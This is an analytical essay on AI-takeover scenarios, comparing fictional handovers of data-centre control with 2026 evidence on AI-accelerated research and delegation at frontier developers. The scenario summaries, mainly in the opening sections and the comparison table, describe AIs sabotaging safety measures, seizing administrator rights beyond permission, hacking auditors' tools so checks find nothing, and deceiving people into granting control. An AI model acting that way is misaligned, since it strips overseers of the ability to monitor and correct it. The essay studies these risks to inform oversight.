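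Deep-2, Agent-4 and Elara-3 design Consensus-1 together and build in a private agreement that divides the resources of outer space among the three of them. Only top US government officials know about the agreement, and most of the leaders who sign the treaty think it is much narrower than it is. This handover is far larger than any in *AI 2027*, and governments approve it publicly.

The treaty is also the story's weakest basis for a forecast. Veld writes that the deal could have collapsed into war, and that he followed the version where it holds partly because it was easier to work out. He tried endings without Consensus-1, or with a more generous version of it, and ran into problems with each. He was surprised that he ended up so close to the milder ending of *AI 2027*, from which he had taken the idea, and could not tell whether that reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination.

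### The chief executive

Kastner's (2025) *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from the AI Futures Project, keeps the dates and models of *AI 2027* but drops the misalignment. The AI systems have the goals their developers intend, but nobody can reliably check what those goals are. Kastner admits that these two assumptions are hard to reconcile, because it is unclear how a company could give an AI the intended goals without being able to inspect them. He also assumes that one company has a clear lead and that its chief executive badly wants power.

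By July 2027, Agent-3 does most of OpenBrain's software research and few people look closely at its work. Copies of Agent-2 and Agent-3 watch the development process and report anything suspicious to human staff. The company set them up mainly to catch spies and hackers, and only secondarily to catch misbehaving AI. The chief executive, who fears the government will soon push him aside, has a private version of Agent-3 that refuses no request and keeps no record of his conversations. He asks it whether he could make the company's models secretly loyal to him. It thinks he could, if it had more access and some of the monitoring stopped.

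OpenBrain's chief executive goes ahead in August. He already has many administrator rights, some of which he gathered in July for this purpose. A few compliant employees give him the rest because he tells them he is investigating insider threats, which sounds reasonable after the recent spy scandal. With the checks switched off, his copies of Agent-3 alter the company's other models. When Agent-4 arrives, it appears to follow OpenBrain's official rules but serves him.

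Later that year the President creates an Oversight Committee, which takes over the company's decisions. The chief executive loses his special access but no longer needs it. Agent-4 passes its loyalty on to Agent-5. Early in 2028 the government merges the computing power of rival American developers into OpenBrain's project, and Agent-5 runs in all the data centers. The rival executives don't trust it and win the right to examine it with their own AI systems. By then Agent-5 controls the data centers it runs on and can hack the examiners' equipment, so the tests find nothing.

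Agent-3 never exceeds its instructions, so a company that checked only whether its AI was obeying would be reassured. The problem is that one person could collect enough access rights to switch off the checks on himself. The committee takes those rights away too late, a few months after he used them, when the loyalty is already in the models.

The AI Futures Project's staff put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that no AI takes over first. If, for illustration, the chance of an AI takeover were one in three, the overall chance of such a dictatorship would be about 1% to 13%. These are guesses by a small group, and they differ by a factor of ten. Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent this kind of coup, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment. That seems plausible, since governments already know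 how to restrict and audit what particular people do.

### Control that people grant and control that AI takes

The scenarios differ most in whether people give the AI the machines or the AI takes them. The labels in the table's last column are an interpretation, since the writers do not use them.

| Story | Work handed over | Date in the story | Reason | Oversight left | Granted or taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
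| *AI 2027* | Security and daily operations, later all of OpenBrain's computing power | September 2027 to mid-2028 | Hacking skill, Chinese spies, the race with China | Officials who accept nearly every recommendation | Granted |
| Shlegeris | Writing code for the data center | None | Implied: the AI is a useful programmer | Staff see what the AI lets them see | Coding granted, administrator rights taken |
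| Cotra | Research in many fields | Soon after Magma puts Alex to work | Profit and the race for powerful AI | Rewards based on broad results | Granted; staff lose track, and the AI later seizes control |
| Clymer | The company's research and development | Within two years of early 2025 | Commercial and geopolitical competition | Safety measures that U3 sabotages | Research granted, infrastructure taken |
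| Veld, DeepCent | Security, training code, choice of experiments | By early October 2027 | None given | Monitoring that Deep-1 gets around | Granted, then secretly exceeded |
| Veld, OpenBrain | Much of the company's security | September 2027 | None given | Staff who miss the theft | Granted, then abused |
| Veld, the treaty | Enforcing limits on AI, on most of the world's AI chips | End of 2028 | To keep rival countries to the treaty | Little, once Consensus-1 replaces the emergency inspections | Granted by leaders who mostly don't know the terms |
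| Kastner | Most software research, later the merged American data centers | July 2027 to early 2028 | Fast research, then the lead over China | A committee that the AI influences | Granted, but a chief executive secretly takes command of the AI |

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly counts it as loss of control both when people passively give control up and when AI systems actively undermine it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) traces this distinction to Bengio's work and describes the passive kind as people ceasing to exercise meaningful oversight. Giving an AI control over some work is not yet a loss of control in that sense, as long as people can still check it.

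Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish an AI system's affordances, its means of affecting the world, from its permissions, the authorizations to use them. In these terms, an AI takes control when it uses an affordance for a purpose that nobody authorized. Shlegeris's AI clearly does this, but Agent-4 at OpenBrain is a harder case because it had permission to handle security and let the theft through by doing the job badly. Someone who checked Agent-4's actions against its permissions might find nothing wrong.

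When a company grants an AI control, it usually leaves a dated record, such as a changed setting, a signed policy or new account rights. An outsider with the right to ask can therefore find out what the AI may do, who agreed to it and whether people can still withdraw that control. The outsider can also ask how often staff turn down the AI's requests. In *AI 2027*, that rate would have fallen almost to zero by mid-2028, while the written rules still required approval.

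Some of this evidence is already public. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use companies' own publications to track how far real developers have delegated doing research, reviewing it and making decisions about it to AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its code base and "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and decisions about releasing models. Later they write that people still make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead, and the sources they cite fit this more cautious reading better.

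Those figures describe research. They don't show who allocates chips, grants access rights or monitors the network, which matters more in a scenario about data centers. They are also hard to compare, because each company chooses what to disclose and how to measure it. Pistillo and colleagues want a US standards body to set a minimum level of disclosure. That would help a good deal with control that companies grant, but not with control that an AI takes without the company's knowledge.

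Detecting that an AI has taken control of machines requires inspecting them in a way the AI cannot influence. Even then, a clean result may be weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI secretly controls part of a cluster, and her tests never raise false alarms. If the tests would catch the AI half the time, a clean result should lower her estimate to about 5%. If her tools run on machines the AI may already control, and would catch it only one time in twenty, a clean result should lower her estimate only to about 9.5%. The rival executives in Kastner's story are in this second situation, so they are right to remain suspicious. The committee treats the clean tests as settling the question and attributes the executives' doubts to envy.

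The two kinds of control can also overlap, since an AI may obtain real permission by deception. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate people into granting them more permissions. Agent-5's presentation to OpenBrain's committee could be an example. The treaty could be another, since only the American government knows about the private agreement built into Consensus-1. Kastner's chief executive does the same to his own employees. In each case the record would show a valid approval, so an investigator would also need to find out what the people who gave it believed at the time.

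Even that might not settle who is in charge. Kastner points out that a chief executive taking power with a loyal AI would look basically the same from the outside as an AI using a chief executive and later turning on him. The chief executive couldn't tell the difference, because he can't inspect the AI's goals either. Kastner suggests this risk might deter some executives from trying to take power.

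## How fast the scenarios move, and how that compares with 2026

Veld expects roughly the same events whether AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 or in 2035, so for his purposes the speed of the change matters more than the year. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes only about a year and a half to go from an AI that makes its research 50% faster to one whose work the staff can't follow. A company that took ten years to make the same change could train people to check the AI, and could take back a job it had delegated too early.

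### The research progress multiplier

The AI Futures Project measures speed with a research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a developer's algorithms improve with AI help than they would without it. At a multiplier of 3, the developer makes in one week the algorithmic progress that would otherwise take three. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips. If half of the developer's progress came from algorithms and half from chips, a multiplier of 3 would only double the overall pace.

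In *AI 2027*, the multiplier on the speed of AI research is 1.5 in early 2026, when OpenBrain uses Agent-1 for its own research. It reaches 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 25 in August and 50 in September, when Agent-4 is already running the company's security. At 50, a week brings almost a year of progress at the old rate.

People cannot read faster to keep up with faster research. Suppose senior staff spent 10% of their time checking research results before AI helped. Checking as carefully would take 40% of their time at a multiplier of 4, all of it at 10, and two and a half times their available hours at 25.

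Human review can limit how much AI speeds up work, and Anthropic has already run into a mild version of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint there by June 2026, and that the company called it a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Under that law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If people must approve each result before work continues, and approval takes 10% of the original time, the process can run at most ten times faster. For the process to run 25 times faster, approval must take less than 4% of the original time, and for 50 times faster, less than 2%. At 50 times the speed, a 40-hour project would take 48 minutes, including every human approval. Running many projects in parallel helps only if people can approve many more results per hour.

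The later multipliers in *AI 2027* are therefore possible only if people have mostly stopped approving things in advance, so a developer has to choose between prior approval and that speed.

Anthropic's internal study, published in October 2026, suggests how close real teams are to this choice. Its AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, as Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, and the work of setting up and supervising agents grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). These are the company's own figures. The waiting is partly reassuring because it means people still direct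 the agents.

### How the authors grade themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell short, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. The team also judged that the leading US companies were within two months of one another, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain's rivals trail it by three to nine months.

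In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. Some of that rise may come from the grading, because the team dropped several old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The team found that the early 2026 chapter, about automated coding, was very close to events, while the mid-2026 chapter was more of a miss. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against current AI agents, so they had not reached the level of security the story gives OpenBrain. In *AI 2027* the Chinese threat is a large part of the reason for handing security to Agent-4, so a date calculated from pace alone assumes that this or a similar reason arises on time.

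The multiplier, which the team usually calls uplift, scored only 17%. In an exchange with a critic at Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, one of the graders explained that the score was so low mostly because the team had changed its mind about the starting level. In an invented example, a forecaster believes in April 2025 that the multiplier is 1.2 and predicts that it will be 1.7 a year later, but it is actually 1.0 and rises to 1.3. The multiplier has then made 20% of the predicted rise if measured from 1.2, but 60% if measured from its true starting point.

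The team says it made the mistake because the first careful experiment on the subject came out after *AI 2027* did. In that experiment, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. When METR (2026) repeated the work with later tools, programmers from the original group took about 18% less time and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no speedup. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because some programmers avoided the experiment or held back tasks when they expected AI to help a lot. Even so, the AI Futures Project now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about what it had believed uplift to be in early 2025.

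### What is known about Anthropic's pace

Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic points out in *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at level 3 does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, with more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above and none at level 5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal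 records, and its own models did the rating.

The index measures who does the work, which is only loosely related to how fast the work gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times faster. Much of the rest has presumably sped up too, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. But two months later, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Its team had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 staff. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95%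 interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up and so could not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

The 1.9 figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The earlier period may have been unusually slow, and benchmarks favor tasks with answers that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's analysis is independent, but it relies on Anthropic's data, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

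METR's figure also differs from the research progress multiplier. It covers all progress, including the part that comes from more chips, and it compares one period with another instead of work with AI and work without it. As a rough conversion, if the pace rose by 0.9 of the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of that rise, AI added 0.72 of the old rate. If half of the old rate came from algorithms, the multiplier is about 2.4, and if three quarters did, it is about 2. By the team's account, the scenario reaches a multiplier of 1.9 at the end of 2026. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that reality is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. His conclusion is hard to reconcile with the August grading but doesn't quite contradict it, because METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released and that the graders could not have seen.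 As of late November, the AI Futures Project's list of posts included no new timelines update.

On the same arithmetic, AI alone would make Anthropic about 1.7 times faster, just short of a doubling, but METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values on both sides of a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the line its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

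Other figures from Anthropic are much higher but are weaker evidence. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that this implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if a line of code is worth as much as before and standard economic assumptions hold, though he presents this as his own opinion and notes that colleagues disagree (Kwa, 2026). In October, staff using the best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

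| Measure | Result | Whose data | Whose analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | About 12 times | Anthropic staff, self-reported | METR, which treats it as very weak |
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Anthropic, self-reported | Kwa infers more than 2 times per researcher |
| Research that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic, self-reported | Anthropic |
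| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Anthropic, partly redacted | METR |
| Time open-source programmers need, late-2025 tools | 4% to 18% less | METR's experiment | METR |

The smallest gain in the table comes from its only experiment. The groups differ too much for a direct comparison, since volunteers maintaining open-source projects don't work like researchers at a frontier developer. But self-reported gains tend to be large, and in METR's first experiment the programmers' impressions of their own speed were unreliable.

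### Turning pace into dates

In the scenario, published in April 2025, Agent-4 is running security in September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months, until December 2027. At 75%, it would take nearly 39 months, until June 2028.

| Multiplier | Date in *AI 2027* | At 90% of the pace | At 75% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
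| 3 | January 2027 | March 2027 | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| 4 | March 2027 | May 2027 | October 2027 | December 2027 |
| 25 | August 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 | August 2028 |
| 50 | September 2027 | December 2027 | June 2028 | September 2028 |

The authors' own conversion looks earlier because it dates a different event. In their August update, they write that at 75% of the pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The authors also count from April 2025, but their scenario has the automated coder arriving at the start of 2027, eight months before the September handover. At 75% of the pace, those eight months become almost eleven, which accounts for the difference between the two results.

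Stretching the whole calendar assumes that reality will stay slower by the same factor. The handover would come earlier if the world instead kept pace with the scenario from August 2026 on. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 16 months to August 2026 covered 12 months of the story, up to April 2026. The handover was another 17 months away in the story, and counting those months from August 2026 gives January 2028, five months earlier than the table. METR's finding of an acceleration makes this version more plausible than it was in August. The handover could also come later than the table shows. In February the team expected growth in training compute and staff to slow down, so it moved its estimate of the period from full coding automation to superintelligence from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

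The August update also forecasts the automated coder in other ways. The simplest subtracts one from the speedup that AI gives programmers and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses are a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and leads to about May 2028. The date depends heavily on the current speedup, which nobody has measured well. Starting from the speedup of 4 that Anthropic staff reported in April 2026 gives September 2027, while starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, gives spring 2030.

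All these dates are conditional on developers going as fast as technology allows, as the authors have said since August. The forecasts therefore leave out deliberate slowdowns such as OpenAI's training pauses in 2026.

### Whether the speedup feeds itself

The jump from a multiplier of 4 to one of 50 within six months requires a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research into still better AI. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of this loop in a July 2026 post for METR and asked whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Better AI does research faster, but researchers use up the easier ideas first, so each new improvement takes more work.

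Suppose the first doubling in the efficiency of a company's algorithms takes 12 months. If research speeds up enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into five years, though some other limit would be reached first. If the growing difficulty outweighs the speedup and each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, progress slows down even with AI doing all the research. A single rise in pace, like the one METR found at Anthropic, is compatible with either pattern. We could only tell them apart by seeing whether the pace keeps rising.

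Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the feedback is weak. In his September 2026 essay "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", he interpreted the results of OpenAI's models on the company's real research tasks as flat. Todd took a similar view that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, writing that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Better training methods can produce that kind of acceleration without AI doing any of the research.

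Naam's and Todd's arguments are weaker because they predate METR's assessment. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump in the spring, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence most relevant to Naam's argument.

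At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some experts saw the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools, while others thought it could bring extreme risks. Participants disagreed on how likely those risks were.

### Objections to the timeline model

The best-known technical criticism came in June 2025 from a blogger who writes as titotal, and it concerned the model behind the scenario's date for superhuman coding. The model extrapolates time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, whatever the starting horizon. The curve therefore reaches infinity on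 a fixed date because of its assumed shape, and titotal argued that the team had too little evidence for that shape. He also pointed out that a graph the team had shared did not match its model.

The authors replied at the time and have since accepted part of this. In their February grading, they acknowledge the error in the graph, which affects the score. Horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected trajectory but only 0.66 times the pace of the one the team had published. They have also replaced the model. Lifland writes that he had forecast a superhuman coder for 2030, later than the old model's December 2028, because he distrusted models of this kind, and that 2030 now looks closer to right. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the original forecast, had also been doubtful, expecting superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters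 expected.

The August update gives most weight to programmers' speedup, in response to the complaint about horizons, and uses revenue and horizons as additional methods. All three gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, since the same people chose the inputs for each method. They admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple speedup model before he set his own inputs for it.

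A reader of the update raised a different objection, that an AI might make engineers 20 times faster and still produce nothing on its own, so the speedup doesn't show that a company could do without them. An AI that could replace engineers should be able to finish work without help, and the reader thought evidence of this should count for more. Anthropic's index also suggests that AI can't replace engineers for now, since none of its work had reached the fully autonomous level in August.

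### If progress levels off

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, includes a scenario in which AI progress levels off instead of accelerating. CFG started from 25 factors that might shape the path of AI and built its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, around the same time as *AI 2027*, so the two rest on similar evidence. Anthropic has considered a similar future, in which growth curves flatten or energy and chips run short. It thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, according to The Decoder. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in that view, but METR's assessment gives it some support for the next year.

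A handover could still happen if AI capabilities plateaued. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a company could keep giving today's models more of its cluster operations for years without any improvement in them. But people would have more time to watch how the models behave in each job. At a multiplier of 2, staff who spent 10% of their time checking results would need to spend 20%, which a company can manage if it wants to. A plateau that began after the multiplier had passed 10 would help much less, because the AI would already be producing more than the staff could check and would continue to do so.

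## Why a developer would let AI run its infrastructure

A developer whose AI does most of the research could still keep people in charge of access rights, the scheduler and final security decisions, and let the AI work within those limits. The scenarios suggest four reasons why a developer would let the AI run the cluster and guard the network instead: the AI is the best hacker available, rivals and spies make delay risky, better use of the chips is worth money, and people can't keep up with the number of changes. All four are good reasons to give AI more of the work, but weaker reasons to give it authority, meaning the power to make a change without anyone else's agreement.

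### Hackers, rivals and idle chips

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the case for putting Agent-4 in charge of OpenBrain's cybersecurity assumes that Agent-4 can find weaknesses people would miss, that attackers will use those weaknesses unless somebody closes them, and that Agent-4 will honestly report and fix what it finds. OpenBrain has good evidence of Agent-4's skill and, from the theft of Agent-2, of the threat. It has little evidence that Agent-4 is honest, and by the end of September it has some evidence that Agent-4 is dishonest.

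The assumption about skill already looks reasonable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that since developing Claude Mythos Preview, the company has used its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests AI. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that an automated system for testing filters against biological weapons requests had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. That result is weak evidence of how well AI would defend a network.

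An AI that finds security weaknesses could report them to engineers, who would check and install the patches, but this would delay the fixes. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software, and that patching them became the slow part. Suppose an AI reports 200 weaknesses a day and engineers can check 50 patches a day. After 30 days, 4,500 known weaknesses are still open. A manager who thinks a break-in is likely this month and a treacherous AI is unlikely will be tempted to let the AI install the patches itself.

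Speed also matters once an intruder is inside. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, cites a survey in which organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and argues that even a few days is too long when the insider is an AI agent. This is a strong reason to let software stop things without asking a person first. Anthropic already does so in some tests, where a monitoring program blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Letting an AI stop things is safer than letting it grant access, because a mistaken stop usually just delays work, while a mistaken grant may be impossible to undo. A developer could therefore let an AI freeze accounts but require a person to create or restore them.

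How much a developer loses by delaying depends on how close its rivals are and how much they would gain by getting ahead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the company that first automates its AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable workers, can pull further ahead of the rest. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind when OpenBrain's leaders discuss whether to stop using Agent-4.

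How much a human check matters in such a race depends on how much it slows the work. Suppose a developer is two months ahead of a rival that moves at the same speed. If approvals slow the developer by 10%, it loses about three days of its lead each month, and the lead lasts 20 months. If approvals halve its speed, the lead lasts four months. The race is therefore a strong argument against checking every research result by hand, but a much weaker one against having a person approve changes to access rights, as long as such changes are rare.

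Spies can also push a company to give AI less access. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because well-funded attackers would want Mythos and partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its access controls. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain responds to a similar threat by handing security to its best model. Anthropic's response shows that a company in a competitive market can divert months of product work to security, though it wasn't facing a rival with a stolen copy of its model.

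If an AI got 5% more useful work out of OpenBrain's $100 billion cluster, the gain would be worth about as much as $5 billion of new hardware. In a recent example at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Anthropic reports that Claude found the obscure setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days.

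Claude needed access for that work, but most of the value came from the diagnosis. Most of the value of a better scheduling rule likewise comes from devising it. If an engineer takes a day to approve a rule that will run for three months, the company loses only about 1% of the benefit. Delay matters more when a decision is urgent. If, for illustration, a training job uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, every hour of waiting costs $200,000. That is a reason to let software restart jobs and take faulty machines out of service on its own, as ordinary programs already do, but not to let an AI decide which team gets the chips next month.

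### Too many changes to approve

The number of infrastructure changes more directly affects how much authority AI gets. Once there are too many for people to read, and blocking the unread ones would be too disruptive, a company will either approve them unread or stop requiring human approval.

Software has already taken over some human approvals on a small scale in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which used to ask the user's permission at each turn. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic considered the method fallible and built a mode that approves safer actions automatically. Since users were barely using their authority, handing part of it to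 software seemed to sacrifice little oversight.

*Claude on call* reports that every code change at Anthropic still has a named human owner and needs approval before it joins the main code base. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, which makes it useful as an extra check but a poor replacement for the existing checks.

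A company can review some changes more closely than others. Suppose AI systems make 10,000 changes a day, and 20 of them affect who may log in, start a job or read the model weights. Two engineers could read those 20 carefully and leave the rest to automated review. This would stop working if the AI systems also needed to make thousands of changes a day to the sensitive code. It is an open question whether they would need to, and the answer matters a great deal for every scenario that includes a handover.

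### How much sensitive code a developer would need

Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, published in 2025, addresses this question, starting from the situation *AI 2027* describes for March 2027, when OpenBrain's AI coders are equivalent to about 6 million human programmers. Security-critical infrastructure includes the job scheduler, the operating system, the software that controls the network, and the programs that isolate jobs running on the same server.

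In the more hopeful case, the AI systems only use this infrastructure, with roughly the permissions of a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. They can design new training methods, write code and submit jobs, and the scheduler blocks a job from accessing anything it doesn't have permission for. Human engineers maintain the scheduler and decide who gets which permissions. If existing systems are good enough for this, a developer can automate its research almost completely while humans still control access rights.

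In the worse case, AI systems also write the infrastructure. By Redwood's rough numbers, they would do the work of 6 million programmers, about 10,000 times as many as the leading developer had in mid-2025, which implies that it had about 600. If only 0.1% of the AI systems' effort went into infrastructure, that would equal the work of 6,000 programmers, ten times the developer's whole human programming staff.

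Redwood Research gives several reasons why a developer might end up in the worse case. One is that AI labor is cheap compared with computing power. Researchers today waste some machine time to save their own, for example by giving each project a separate, freshly built software environment. In the scenario, the developer has about 7 times as much computing power as in mid-2025 but 10,000 times as many programmers, so each programmer has about 1/1,400 as much computing power. It might then be more efficient to put many AI workers on the same machine. But the separation that prevents accidents between workers also contains an untrustworthy one, and information leaks between users of a shared machine can be hard to prevent without wasting capacity.

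In this case, a developer could lose protection by no longer using the safeguards it already has, even if no AI writes new infrastructure. But AI workers can follow tedious permission rules that human staff would find maddening, so a developer could also gain protection by splitting access rights much more finely than it does today.

New hardware could also force a developer to change sensitive code. Customers can program some recent networking equipment, and the code that controls it is still immature. Rewriting old infrastructure might make the whole cluster faster, although Redwood guesses that most gains in training efficiency would come from less sensitive places, such as new model designs. Finally, the developer might want new infrastructure for security. Its managers might fear that widely used software contains flaws that a foreign government already knows about, or they might need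 to rebuild a data center quickly when they can no longer rely on a cloud provider.

Human control of access rights therefore fails when one of these pressures creates more new sensitive code than people can review, or makes the existing barriers too burdensome to keep. Redwood is unsure how likely that is. It consulted infrastructure engineers at AI companies, but most had not thought through what their work would look like with millions of AI programmers.

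Some of the pressures are already visible. Anthropic reports that its daily merged changes grew more than tenfold, that the system storing its code became its biggest development bottleneck, and that it moved to a system of its own within five months. Such a system records who changed what, so it is at least close to security-critical. Anthropic is also building its own data centers and running more software directly on the machines, and in October 2026 it added security goals for both. Neither source specifies how much of the new code Claude wrote, but it was presumably a good deal, since Claude writes most of the company's code. Anthropic's changes are still far smaller than those Redwood has in mind, and a team of human engineers can probably follow them.

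Keeping humans in control of access rights removes one large source of danger, but it wouldn't make a developer safe. Redwood Research thinks an AI with ordinary researcher permissions could do serious harm by misusing them, and that a wildly superintelligent AI could probably get past a good cloud provider's defenses. Human control of access rights would help most before AI reaches that level.

### What Claude does at Anthropic, and who decides

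Anthropic has described in some detail how it uses AI in its own operations. It gives Claude a lot of the work but, in most of the cases it describes, much less of the authority.

Engineers on call must be available to deal with failures at any hour. Anthropic reports that for several months Claude has been the first responder to failures in the automated system that tests and builds the company's code. It reads the alerts and uses written criteria to decide whether to wake an engineer or wait until morning. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. At ten one night, a colleague told the on-call engineer that about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a setting switched on that morning and judged that it would be safe to switch it off. The engineer asked the colleague to do that, and Claude then checked that the tests were running again.

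When Claude has a fix, it most often proposes a code change, which the engineer reviews and installs. But the engineer who built the system has also created a separate agent that runs with his permissions. It releases new features gradually and raises or lowers their share of traffic by itself, which gives it real authority, though only over one team's releases. Claude also decides which alerts can wait. That power is easier to overlook, but if Claude wrongly files an alert as minor, an engineer may not look at it that night.

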